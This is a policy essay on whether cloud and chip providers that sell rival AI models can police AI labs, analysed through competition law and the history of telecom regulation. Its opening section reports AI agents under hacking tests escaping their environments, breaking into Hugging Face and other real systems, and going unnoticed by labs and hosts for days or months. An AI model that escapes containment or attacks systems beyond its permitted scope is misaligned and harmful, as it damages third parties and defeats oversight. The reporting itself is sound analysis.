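In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The worst of the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, before it knew who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI didn't realise its agents had done it until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

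OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over a software store inside the research environment. They shut it down, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI had far more access than any outside host and employed people to respond to such alerts. If they could misread the signs, a cloud provider could easily miss them even without bias.

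Several companies' machines played a part in the incident, as the table shows.

| Host | Its part in the incident | Known to have noticed? | What it could probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud provider, not named | Ran at least part of the research environment | No | Activity on OpenAI's account, but not the agents' reasoning |
| Modal, a cloud compute company | Hosted a customer's application that the agents took over and used as a relay | No | Unusual traffic from one customer |
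| A file storage service, not named | Held files and stolen credentials in a user's account | No | Activity on that account, and files open to the public |
| Hugging Face | Hosted the data and systems that the agents attacked | Yes, and told law enforcement | Its own security records |

Modal confirmed that the agents hadn't broken into its platform. They got in through the customer's application, which didn't require a login, so the activity may have looked to Modal like a customer's program fetching things from the internet.

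OpenAI's cloud provider is the host that matters most here, because several of the companies that rent compute to OpenAI also own part of it. The technical report mentions OpenAI's "public cloud environment" without naming the provider, and OpenAI uses so many suppliers that picking Microsoft or Amazon would be a guess. OpenAI's account of how it discovered the problem mentions Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's own alerts, but no warning from a provider.

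The provider may have had some relevant records. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July concerned unusual requests related to digital identities, and agents also opened new public entry points into OpenAI's cloud account that day. If the identity requests went through the provider's login service, the provider probably logged them. But to notice a problem, someone would have had to examine those logs and know what was normal for a lab that runs hacking tests. Cloud providers usually leave that work to the customer or sell it as an extra service.

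After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems during testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That incident dated from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

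No known public account names the hosts of Anthropic's tests or mentions a warning from any of them. Anthropic found the incidents by reading transcripts, which its compute providers normally can't do, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

Later discoveries didn't come from hosts either. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which OpenAI disclosed five days later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

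The providers may have stayed silent about these incidents because they saw nothing, or because they saw something and were protecting their customers. The first explanation is more likely, because even the labs missed so much on their own systems. With the labs' permission, the providers could help settle the question by disclosing whether their security teams received any alerts from the labs' accounts in those weeks, and how they handled them.

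## Must a provider serve its rivals? The essential-facilities doctrine

Competition law sometimes requires a company to deal with its rivals, so a cloud provider that cuts off an AI lab might have to justify the decision in court, whereas one that overlooks a danger at the lab rarely will. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a court may order a company to share an input that its rivals can't do without or duplicate, such as the only railway bridge into a city. If compute were an essential facility, a provider with its own models would need a good reason to refuse a lab, and safety would be an obvious one to give.

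### How American courts created the duty and then narrowed it

The doctrine began with a railway case, *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of companies controlled the facilities that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let the group continue if it admitted other railways or charged them on nearly equal terms, according to *Competition and Monopoly*, a report by the U.S. Department of Justice, which withdrew it in 2009.

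*Otter Tail* (1973) applied a similar duty to a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in small towns, and when some towns set up their own power systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power. It said it needed its lines for its present and future customers. The Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that the company's only reason for refusing was to protect its monopoly.

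The best-known test comes from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), a Seventh Circuit appeals court decision about a long-distance company that needed to connect to AT&T's local networks. In a passage quoted by the Disruptive Competition Project, the court said a plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist refused to let the competitor use it, and that the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

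In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court reached a similar result with different reasoning. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because a company that gives up profitable sales may hope to earn more later, once competition is weaker.

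The legal scholar Phillip Areeda objected in 1989 that "essential facility" had become an epithet without limits, and argued that a court shouldn't impose a duty to deal that it can't explain or supervise. His view prevailed at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and regulators had already made it pay $13 million for failing to fill competitors' orders properly. A customer of one competitor then sued under antitrust law and lost. The Court said that forced sharing could discourage companies from building networks, and that judges were badly suited to setting prices and quantities. It neither accepted nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine, but said that it "serves no purpose" where access already exists.

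One part of *Trinko* would help an AI lab that was refused compute. Verizon had never sold the disputed parts of its network to the public, whereas the companies in *Otter Tail* and *Aspen Skiing* refused to sell a rival something they already sold to others. Cloud providers are more like those companies, because they sell compute to almost anyone.

The Ninth Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2026) is less helpful to labs, and it binds federal courts in California and Washington State, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters. Apple had stopped sharing a kind of heart-rate data that AliveCor's app used to detect irregular heartbeats. AliveCor lost because Apple's competing feature didn't use that data either, and Apple did share the data its own feature used. The court said the doctrine doesn't entitle a competitor to whatever would help it make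 a better product. A lab with access to the same chips as the provider's own model team would probably lose for the same reason.

The doctrine still has defenders. In *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, Erik Hovenkamp (2022) argues that courts judge all refusals to deal by one standard that is "virtually impossible to satisfy", even though different refusals raise different economic concerns. As the Ninth Circuit summarises his argument, some refusals resemble tying, in which a company uses its power over one product to sell another. The comparison fails if the rival is asking for help to build something it couldn't build alone. A lab that pays for chips to run its own model seems closer to the tying case than AliveCor was. In *Antitrust for the AI Era*, Kanter (2026) points to three appeals court decisions since 2020 as signs that refusal claims survived *Trinko*. In one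 of them, the court rejected Comcast's argument that they had not.

### The European rule after Android Auto

European law also started with a demanding test. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a dominant company must share such a network only if the network is indispensable to the rival, refusing access would probably eliminate all competition from that rival, and the refusal has no objective justification. The publisher could sell its papers by post and in shops, so it didn't qualify.

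Microsoft lost a similar dispute in 2007, when a lower EU court upheld an order requiring it to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. The court rejected Microsoft's argument that sharing the information would reduce its incentive to innovate.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 removed the indispensability requirement for many platforms. The Italian energy company Enel had an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and wanted it to work with Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a refusal can be illegal even if the app can succeed without the platform, provided that the owner built the platform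 for others to use and that access would make the app more attractive. The owner must still be dominant, and the refusal must be capable of harming competition.

Lawyers disagree about how much the *Android Auto* judgment changed the law. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Android Auto* (2025) describes it as the end of a long dilution of the indispensability test. Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, replies that *Bronner* was always the exception. He heads the competition team in the European Commission's legal service but was writing in a personal capacity. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* warns that the new rule could weaken the incentive to invest if courts apply it beyond digital platforms, which the Court's wording seems to allow.

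### Chips

Nvidia is the supplier most likely to count as a monopolist. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, calls it the dominant supplier and notes that it could favour labs in which it owns shares. She knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She also argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour those labs. This seems too strong, since directors have wide discretion and Nvidia profits from selling to every lab.

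A lab can't realistically make its own advanced chips. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* estimates that a chip factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build, and only one company could make Nvidia's best chips in 2023. But a lab can use designs other than Nvidia's, as Anthropic does, so it is hard to call any one design essential.

Nvidia also competes very little with the labs. The *MCI* test applies when a monopolist denies a facility to its own competitor, but a lab that Nvidia refused to supply would mainly compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, in which Nvidia owns shares. To apply the test, a court would have to decide that helping a partly owned company is enough like helping oneself, which no court did in the cases described here.

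### Cloud capacity

No cloud provider looks like a monopolist under American law. In a 1945 opinion, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, about 60% was doubtful and 33% was too little. Slawson gives Amazon 32% of the general cloud market in 2023, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. SpaceX has since become a large supplier of AI compute, and Google's minimum contract accounts for only about 14% of what Anthropic has committed to compute and infrastructure. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) suggests that strong competition in AI could last, though with some chokepoints.

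A lab that had spent years adapting its software to Google's chips could argue for a narrower market, in which only Google could supply what it needed. Courts sometimes accept markets limited to one company's products, but the argument is difficult. JD Supra's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* describes a plaintiff who made a similar argument and adequately alleged high switching costs, but not other things the court required. The same judge thought that ending the plaintiff's access to interconnection services could count as a refusal to deal under *Aspen Skiing*, but dismissed that claim too, partly because the plaintiff hadn't shown a specific intent to monopolise.

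Labs can also duplicate the facility, given time. OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre programme with partners in January 2025, and the first site, in Texas, was partly running by that September, after more than a year of construction. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025. These projects take much longer than the notice SpaceX must give before leaving its contracts, so a lab could be unable to replace a provider's machines within a year but able to do so within three. The *Bronner* test concerns whether a competitor could create an alternative at all, so a temporary shortage would be a weak basis for a permanent duty to serve rivals.

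Labs mostly complain about delays, prices and rationing, and the American doctrine does little about these. In *AliveCor*, the court repeated that the doctrine doesn't guarantee access in the most profitable form. But bad service can be evidence against a monopolist. In *MCI*, the court upheld a finding that AT&T had knowingly supplied unsuitable connections to hinder MCI. European law is more useful for such complaints. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* explains that, even before *Android Auto*, a rival that already had access on unfair terms didn't have to prove that the facility was indispensable.

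Feasibility is the hardest condition to meet during a shortage. A power line with spare capacity can carry a rival's electricity without cutting off anyone else, but a chip that is training Claude can't train Grok at the same time. *Essential Facilities* argues that the doctrine works best where a facility has spare capacity and the newcomer wants the same terms as existing users. Without spare capacity, a judge would have to decide which customer should lose its chips, which is roughly the kind of supervision Areeda thought courts should avoid.

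A shortage of chips also gives a provider a lawful reason to refuse its rivals. Slawson describes a three-part test that a federal court used in a case against Facebook. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship, must still sell the same product to similar customers, and must have sacrificed short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose that is the only conceivable explanation. A dominant cloud provider that left chips idle to keep them from rival labs would probably lose, but it would probably win if it moved the chips to its own model and the model improved a great deal. Slawson thinks it might win even if the model hardly improved, because it could say it had hoped for a bigger improvement.

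The European answer could be different, because a dominant company's own commercial interest isn't an acceptable reason for refusing to support others on an open platform, according to Van Bael & Bellis (2025). Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) explains that a lack of staff or other resources can justify a delay. But the Android Auto judgment concerned the work of connecting an app, and it offers little guidance on dividing a fixed supply of machines among competing customers.

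The provider's reason for building the machines may also matter. AWS has always rented its computers to outsiders, so the *Android Auto* rule fits it fairly well. SpaceX could argue that the stricter *Bronner* test should apply to Colossus 1 because it began as Grok's own data centre. Anthropic would answer that the lease had opened the facility to others.

### Cloud marketplaces

The cloud marketplaces that resell Claude aren't essential in the American sense, because Anthropic still earns more than half of its revenue outside them. But they resemble the joint ticket in *Aspen Skiing*. Customers like to buy several companies' models through one account, as skiers liked having all four mountains on one pass. A model that disappears from the account may lose buyers who would otherwise have chosen it.

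If a provider stopped selling Claude but kept other labs' models, it would give up the fees from a profitable relationship. That would be better evidence of an anticompetitive purpose than reallocating scarce chips, though the plaintiff would still have to prove monopoly power. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) discusses a similar conflict between AI companies and app developers, and argues that US antitrust law is unlikely to solve it.

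The marketplaces fit *Android Auto* much better. Providers built them for outside products, and listing one more model needs far less new capacity than training one. A dominant provider that removed Claude in Europe would therefore need a good justification. It might offer a finding like Amazon's about Fable 5 as evidence.

### When safety justifies a refusal

American antitrust law has no separate safety defence. Once a plaintiff shows that a monopolist's conduct harmed competition, the monopolist must usually give a legitimate business reason for it. The plaintiff can then argue that the reason is a pretext or that the harm outweighs the benefit. In a 1992 case about Kodak's refusal to supply spare parts, the Supreme Court said the right to refuse to deal with a competitor exists "only if there are legitimate competitive reasons for the refusal."

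A provider could meet that standard most easily if the danger affected its own service. Suppose a lab's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the provider's network. Suspending the agents would protect the provider's other customers, and any careful host might do the same even if it sold no rival model.

Danger to the wider public is less certain to count as a reason for refusing service. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court wouldn't accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The case concerned an agreement among competitors, so it doesn't settle what one company may do alone. Still, a provider would have a stronger defense if it said that a particular model had helped someone attack a hospital than if it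 said that the world would be safer if Anthropic were smaller.

The security exception in *Android Auto* is also fairly narrow. The owner may refuse if connecting the app would compromise the platform's integrity or security, or would be technically impossible. This would cover a model that attacks the cloud it runs on, but it might not cover a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, because that need not compromise the cloud itself.

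An older European case suggests what a provider should do about a danger of that kind. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company shouldn't act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous when public authorities exist to enforce safety laws. The court also noted that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule on the nails. On this reasoning, a dominant cloud provider should take its evidence to a regulator and let officials decide on a lasting ban. A short suspension while the regulator reviewed the evidence would be easier to defend, especially if waiting might lead to deaths.

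To justify suspending a lab, a provider would therefore need dated evidence of a specific danger, a reason to think the suspension would reduce it, and an explanation of why a milder step wouldn't have been enough. Under *Android Auto*, the dominant company has the initial burden of proving its justification, and the authority must then show why that justification fails.

### How a court could detect a pretext

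In both *MCI* and *Android Auto*, the company gave technical reasons for treating a competitor badly, and its own documents helped undermine those reasons. The table lists the kinds of evidence a court could use in a dispute over compute.

| Evidence | Earlier example | What to examine at a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| The reason changes | Google first said it had no template for apps like Enel's, and later cited security and limited resources | The first notice to the lab and later statements in court |
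| Internal documents contradict it | An AT&T report predicted that the connections it insisted on would worsen MCI's service | Messages among the security, sales and model teams |
| The company's own product carries the same risk | Italy's authority found Enel's app no riskier than Google Maps | The same safety tests on the provider's own model |
| The company ignores the other side | The EU court said that failing to respond can count against a refusal | Replies to the lab's proposed fixes |
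| The refused resource goes to the company's own product | Slawson proposes this test for AI | Where the chips went and whether they improved the provider's model |

An internal document also hurt Google when the case returned to Italy. According to *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, the country's highest administrative court found a document suggesting that Google had excluded the app as a matter of policy, not because of security.

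Comparing products would probably be the most useful test for AI. If Amazon had stopped selling Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could have cited its own finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the same vulnerabilities. Amazon would then have had to explain why it still sold OpenAI's models. It might have answered that Fable's safeguards were blocking access to much more dangerous abilities, as officials believed, but it would have needed evidence for that.

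None of these signs proves bad faith. A security team may discover new reasons as it investigates, and a provider can sincerely fear a model while also hoping to win over that model's customers. Courts can tell a real danger from an invented one more easily than they can decide which of a company's several motives mattered most.

Such cases also take years. Apple cut off AliveCor's data in 2018, and the appeals court ruled in January 2026. Enel launched its app in 2018 and waited until 2025 for the EU judgment. A lab could win after seven years but have already lost its place in the market, unless a judge ordered the provider to keep supplying it during the case.

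### What a duty to serve would do to safety enforcement

The doctrine can give a lab access to machines, but it can't make the provider monitor the lab honestly. A provider under a court order to supply Anthropic would still collect Anthropic's payments, own Anthropic shares and sell its own models. The order wouldn't require the provider to look for dangers or report them, and the doctrine doesn't cover keeping quiet about a dangerous customer, because that isn't a refusal to deal.

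A stronger duty could also discourage justified suspensions. In the earlier example, the provider would suspend a lab for a month if it thought the chance of a serious problem was above 11%, while society's threshold was 2.5%. The suspension cost the lab $0.5 billion, and American antitrust law triples damages, so losing a suit would cost the provider $1.5 billion. A 20% chance of losing would raise the provider's threshold to 26%. Under current American law, a 2% chance may be more realistic, which would raise it only to about 12.5%.

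Liability would be more useful in a shortage, when the same provider would suspend the lab on any pretext. A 4% chance of losing in court would then be enough to bring the provider's threshold for suspending the lab close to society's. Ideally, the law would penalise a provider that invents a danger and protect one that makes an honest mistake, but a provider deciding within hours might not know which of these a judge would later say it had done.

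Reporting a lab to the government carries much less antitrust risk than suspending it. Under American law, a company that sincerely asks officials to act is generally immune from antitrust claims, even if it hopes to hurt a competitor. This immunity doesn't cover a "sham", in which the company uses the government's process itself to cause harm. The Seventh Circuit upheld such a finding against AT&T, which had filed papers with state regulators even though it believed they had no authority to approve them. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would almost certainly be protected, because its researchers had found a real bypass and officials had the power to respond. A strong duty to serve would therefore give providers another reason to report a lab instead of suspending it. That would be an improvement if the regulator could test the provider's claim quickly, but Amazon's report led to a recall before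 any independent body had published an assessment.

The doctrine would also restrict a cloud provider's safety enforcement most where that enforcement was most likely to work. When several clouds compete, none is likely to have a duty to serve, but a lab that one rejects can go to another. A provider that could stop a lab on its own would have to be almost irreplaceable, so it might well be an essential facility.

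## How telecom regulators dealt with carriers that competed with their customers

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T was a nearly irreplaceable supplier. Before 1956 it had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States and provided local service to more than 80% of the country's telephones. It also supplied the telephones and, citing safety, cut off customers who attached anyone else's equipment.

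American and British regulators later spent decades trying to make telephone companies treat their competitors fairly. They used safety standards, separate subsidiaries, audits and a full break-up, leaving a long record of what these remedies cost and how companies got round them.

### Safety as a reason to ban rival equipment

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told sellers and users that its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the regulator, forbade any attachment AT&T hadn't supplied. The maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in December 1948.

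The FCC dismissed the complaint after seven years. It found that the cup did no damage to the telephone company's equipment, but objected that the cup made the speaker sound fainter and less clear to the person at the other end. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that a customer could produce the same muffled sound with a cupped hand, and that the muffling made no difference to anyone outside the conversation. His court set the FCC's decision aside. In a footnote, he criticised a system in which AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

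AT&T then revised its tariff so narrowly that it still banned most outside equipment, including the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, had sold about 3,500 of them by the end of 1966. The FCC struck down the tariff in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, written by Commissioner Johnson (1968), because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices." AT&T had argued that it couldn't be responsible for the network without controlling every part of it, but the FCC found no adequate evidence for this. The FCC also considered it irrelevant whether AT&T had known that the Carterfone was harmless, because AT&T had banned it without regard to its effects.

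The FCC let AT&T block devices that caused actual harm and propose reasonable technical standards. It objected to AT&T treating every competitor's product as dangerous while approving its own similar equipment.

AT&T's case is the closest precedent for a cloud provider judging a rival's safety. AT&T controlled a service that its competitors' customers needed, sold its own version of the competing product, and claimed the right to decide whether the competitors' version was safe. Amazon would be in a similar position if it suspended Claude as dangerous while still selling Nova.

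### The device AT&T required instead

In late 1968, AT&T replaced the ban with a requirement that competitors' equipment connect through a protective device, which AT&T would design, install and maintain at the customer's expense. The FCC let the new tariff take effect without approving it. AT&T had about 1.16 million of these devices in use by July 1978, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE is equipment on the customer's premises).

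Judge Oakes (1983), in *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, describes how the requirement affected Litton, which sold office telephone systems. Litton said the device alone cost more than renting a household telephone from AT&T, so no competitor could enter the household market. It also said the requirement made customers doubt its products, much as they might doubt a foreign car that had to carry a giant fire extinguisher. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of switchboard, but AT&T required the device only at the hotel that had bought its switchboard from the manufacturer, not at the one that leased it from AT&T.

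AT&T's own staff had doubts about the device. In 1968 an internal task force called it "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. An internal report from about 1971 said telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from outside equipment. But in 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed replacing the device with technical standards. Litton left the market a few months later.

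A jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith and awarded Litton $92.3 million, which antitrust law tripled to about $277 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983, nine years after Litton had left. AT&T claimed the immunity that protects companies when they petition the government. That immunity would almost certainly cover Amazon's report on Fable 5, but the court denied it to AT&T because writing the tariff had been AT&T's own business decision.

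AT&T's safety argument had some support outside the company. A National Academy of Sciences study for the FCC found that outside equipment could harm the network and that the protective device was an appropriate safeguard. It found that technical standards could also work, but recommended that a public agency run them. State regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had made service worse. The FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies'. The state regulators had a stake in the outcome, because losing AT&T's equipment income could have pushed up local telephone rates.

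AT&T was right about at least one device. It wanted to put its protective equipment on an answering machine made by Phonemate. The machine's four batteries could do harm because Phonemate had made a design mistake, but the FCC assumed they couldn't. AT&T and Phonemate eventually agreed to put a protective circuit in every machine. A regulator that ignored AT&T because of its motives would have missed this problem.

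### A public standard in place of AT&T's judgement

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration system that let customers connect equipment directly to the network if it met published technical criteria. The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages. Court challenges lasted until October 1977, and office systems like Litton's needed extra protective circuits until 1978, 22 years after the Hush-A-Phone ruling.

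The rules, known as Part 68, are still in force. eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, the government's online text, lists four kinds of harm: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the telephone company's equipment, billing equipment malfunctions, and worse service for people who aren't on the call. The last would not cover the Hush-A-Phone's muffled sound, which affected only people on the call.

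Under Part 68, a telephone company may temporarily disconnect equipment that is causing harm, or that the company reasonably decides is about to cause it. The company must warn the customer first if practicable, but it can act at once in an emergency. After disconnecting, it must promptly tell the customer, allow a chance to fix the problem, and explain how to complain to the FCC. Musk's claimed right to reclaim compute from Anthropic came with none of these protections. Part 68 also doesn't let the company decide alone what counts as harm.

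The FCC stopped approving equipment itself in 2001. According to the Federal Register's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), manufacturers could instead go to a certification body or declare that their own equipment complied. An industry council took over the technical criteria, and its decisions could be appealed to the FCC. The FCC relied on manufacturers' and telephone companies' shared interest in protecting the network, but only after the government had run the standards for about 25 years. By contrast, Anthropic and its cloud providers are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that industry will run from the start.

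Part 68's public criteria and independent tests would transfer to AI better than the standard of proof that went with them. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision as requiring actual harm to the network, or at least a probability of it, before a telephone company could ban a device. That was reasonable when a mistake usually meant a bad line that the company could disconnect. In the earlier suspension example, the possible harm was large enough to make acting worthwhile for society at a 2.5% chance of a serious problem. An AI regulator could copy Part 68's method but allow action on weaker evidence.

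### Four kinds of separation

Part 68 took away AT&T's best excuse for excluding competitors, but AT&T still had reasons to favour its own businesses. So regulators also tried to separate the network from the businesses that used it. The table shows the four main forms of separation, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it requires | Example | Does the parent still gain by favouring its own business? |
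|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Separate books for the network and the competing business | Regional Bell companies under Computer III, from 1986 | Yes |
| Functional | A separate network division, with its own managers and rules for equal treatment | BT's Openreach, from 2005 | Yes, though the division's managers may gain less |
| Legal | A separate company with its own board or officers, under the same parent | AT&T's Computer II subsidiary; Openreach, from 2017 | Yes |
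| Ownership | Different owners for the two businesses | AT&T and its former local companies, from 1984 | No, unless the network company enters the competing business again |

### Separate subsidiaries under Computer II

By the 1960s, companies were using telephone lines to sell computing services, and AT&T could have become their competitor as well as their supplier. In its first set of rules, adopted in 1971, the FCC tried to distinguish communications from data processing. As the two technologies merged, the distinction became unworkable almost as soon as the FCC began to apply it, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982).

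In its Second Computer Inquiry, or Computer II, the FCC separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services, which added computer processing. From 1980 it required AT&T to sell enhanced services and customer equipment only through a separate subsidiary, with its own facilities, staff and accounts for enhanced services. Telephone companies also had to sell transmission to their own enhanced services at the published price. The FCC wanted to prevent AT&T from giving its own services better connections and from charging telephone customers for the costs of its computing business.

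The FCC applied the subsidiary requirement only to AT&T, which it thought was the only company with enough market power to harm competition nationally and enough money to bear the cost. The D.C. Circuit upheld this choice. A similar rule for AI might cover only the largest cloud providers, although a newcomer can become important to a lab within months, as SpaceX did.

The rules let independent companies buy telephone lines on known terms and build online services on them. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the three inquiries didn't invent the internet but "certainly contributed to its success." It's hard to know how much of that contribution came from the subsidiary requirement, because the FCC also required equal prices and left the new services mostly unregulated.

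The best-known drawback of requiring a subsidiary was its effect on voice mail. Telephone companies could provide voice mail cheaply from inside their networks, but because it was an enhanced service they had to offer it through the subsidiary, and for years hardly any households could buy it. In 1997 the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that voice messaging had been worth about $1.27 billion to American consumers in 1994, and blamed regulation for delaying it by years. Critics of the telephone companies replied that other firms could have offered it sooner if the telephone companies had given them better connections.

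### The break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. It called the local exchanges essential facilities that every long-distance company needed, according to *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*. MCI's own lawsuit was based on the same idea. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. It kept long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and most of Bell Labs. The FCC describes the settlement as separating businesses that could be competitive from the local monopoly.

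The new regional companies were still local monopolies, and they could have recreated the problem by starting their own long-distance services. The settlement therefore barred them from long distance, equipment manufacturing and information services. To get an exception, a company had to show there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Federal judge Harold Greene supervised these limits for twelve years. Critics complained that requests for exceptions took far too long, and Greene lifted the ban on information services in 1991 only after an appeals court told him to reconsider it.

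The regional companies also had to give every long-distance company connections as good as AT&T's. Before this, many customers of AT&T's competitors had to dial a long access code for each call. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to 55% in 1994.

Long-distance prices fell too, but the reason is disputed. William Taylor and Lester Taylor argued in 1993 that prices fell no faster than the fees long-distance companies paid to use local networks. The FCC had been lowering those fees and recovering some of the money through a new monthly charge on households, which reached $3.50 in 1989. On this view, customers paid for much of the saving on long-distance calls through their local bills.

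The effects on equipment and research are easier to credit to the opening of the market. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes studied telecom equipment factories from 1974 to 1987 and found that productivity rose mainly because production moved to more efficient factories. This period included both registration and the break-up, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that the break-up increased telecom patenting in the United States by about 19%, with most of the increase coming from companies unrelated to AT&T.

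### Audits and equal access under Computer III

In 1986 the FCC decided that the costs of requiring separate subsidiaries outweighed the benefits. Its new policy, Computer III, would let the regional companies run enhanced services inside their telephone businesses if they followed rules on accounting and equal access. At first, each company had to offer competitors the same connections it used for its own enhanced services. Later it was supposed to divide its network into components that competitors could buy separately and combine in new ways.

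The Ninth Circuit twice rejected the FCC's policy of ending separation. In 1990 it found that accounting rules alone weren't enough to stop the companies from charging telephone customers for other businesses' costs. The FCC then added price caps, yearly independent audits and inspections by its own staff. It also planned to compare the seven companies with one another to detect suspicious costs. In *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the court accepted these measures. But it found that the FCC hadn't explained why ending separation was still safe after the agency gave up on dividing the networks into components, which it had once treated as a condition for the change.

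The court's main example was MemoryCall, a voice-mail service sold by BellSouth, one of the seven regional companies. Georgia's utility regulator found in 1991 that BellSouth had given competing services inferior access to its network, refused to let them put equipment in its exchanges, and timed the release of new network features to suit its own launch. An order from Florida's utility regulator, the PSC, sets out the opposite view, that MemoryCall gave thousands of people affordable voice mail and involved no discrimination.

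The two court rulings changed little in practice. The FCC granted the companies waivers, so they kept selling enhanced services without separate subsidiaries.

BellSouth's timing of new features is the part of this case most relevant to AI, because a cloud provider could likewise give its own model team the newest chips first. Separate accounts wouldn't reveal this if both the team and its rivals paid full price when their chips arrived, so an auditor would also need order and delivery dates.

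Computer III also covered the use of customers' calling records. The telephone companies could use small customers' records to sell them enhanced services unless a customer objected, while competitors needed permission first. The FCC thought this would help create a mass market, and the court accepted the rule in 1994. For customers with more than 20 lines, whose records were more valuable to competitors, the telephone companies needed permission too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold comparable information about customers who buy Claude through their clouds, and could face a similar rule about sharing it with their own model teams.

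### Permission to compete again

Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which replaced the ban on long-distance service, a regional company could offer the service in its home states once the FCC agreed that it had opened its local network to competitors. The Act listed 14 requirements, and companies had to apply one state at a time. An earlier Senate bill, described in *Communications Act of 1994* (Hollings, 1994), had proposed the same kind of arrangement.

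The FCC rejected the first several applications. It approved Bell Atlantic's application for New York in December 1999 and the last remaining application four years later.

Several states hired independent testers. Georgia's regulator ordered tests of whether BellSouth's computer systems could handle large numbers of orders from other telephone companies, according to an old press release by its competitor MCI, *Georgia PSC Takes Important Step Toward Local Phone Choice* (Verizon). In New York, consultants set up a pretend telephone company and placed orders through it. Regulators could test cloud providers the same way, by having a test customer request chips and comparing the response with what the provider's own model team receives.

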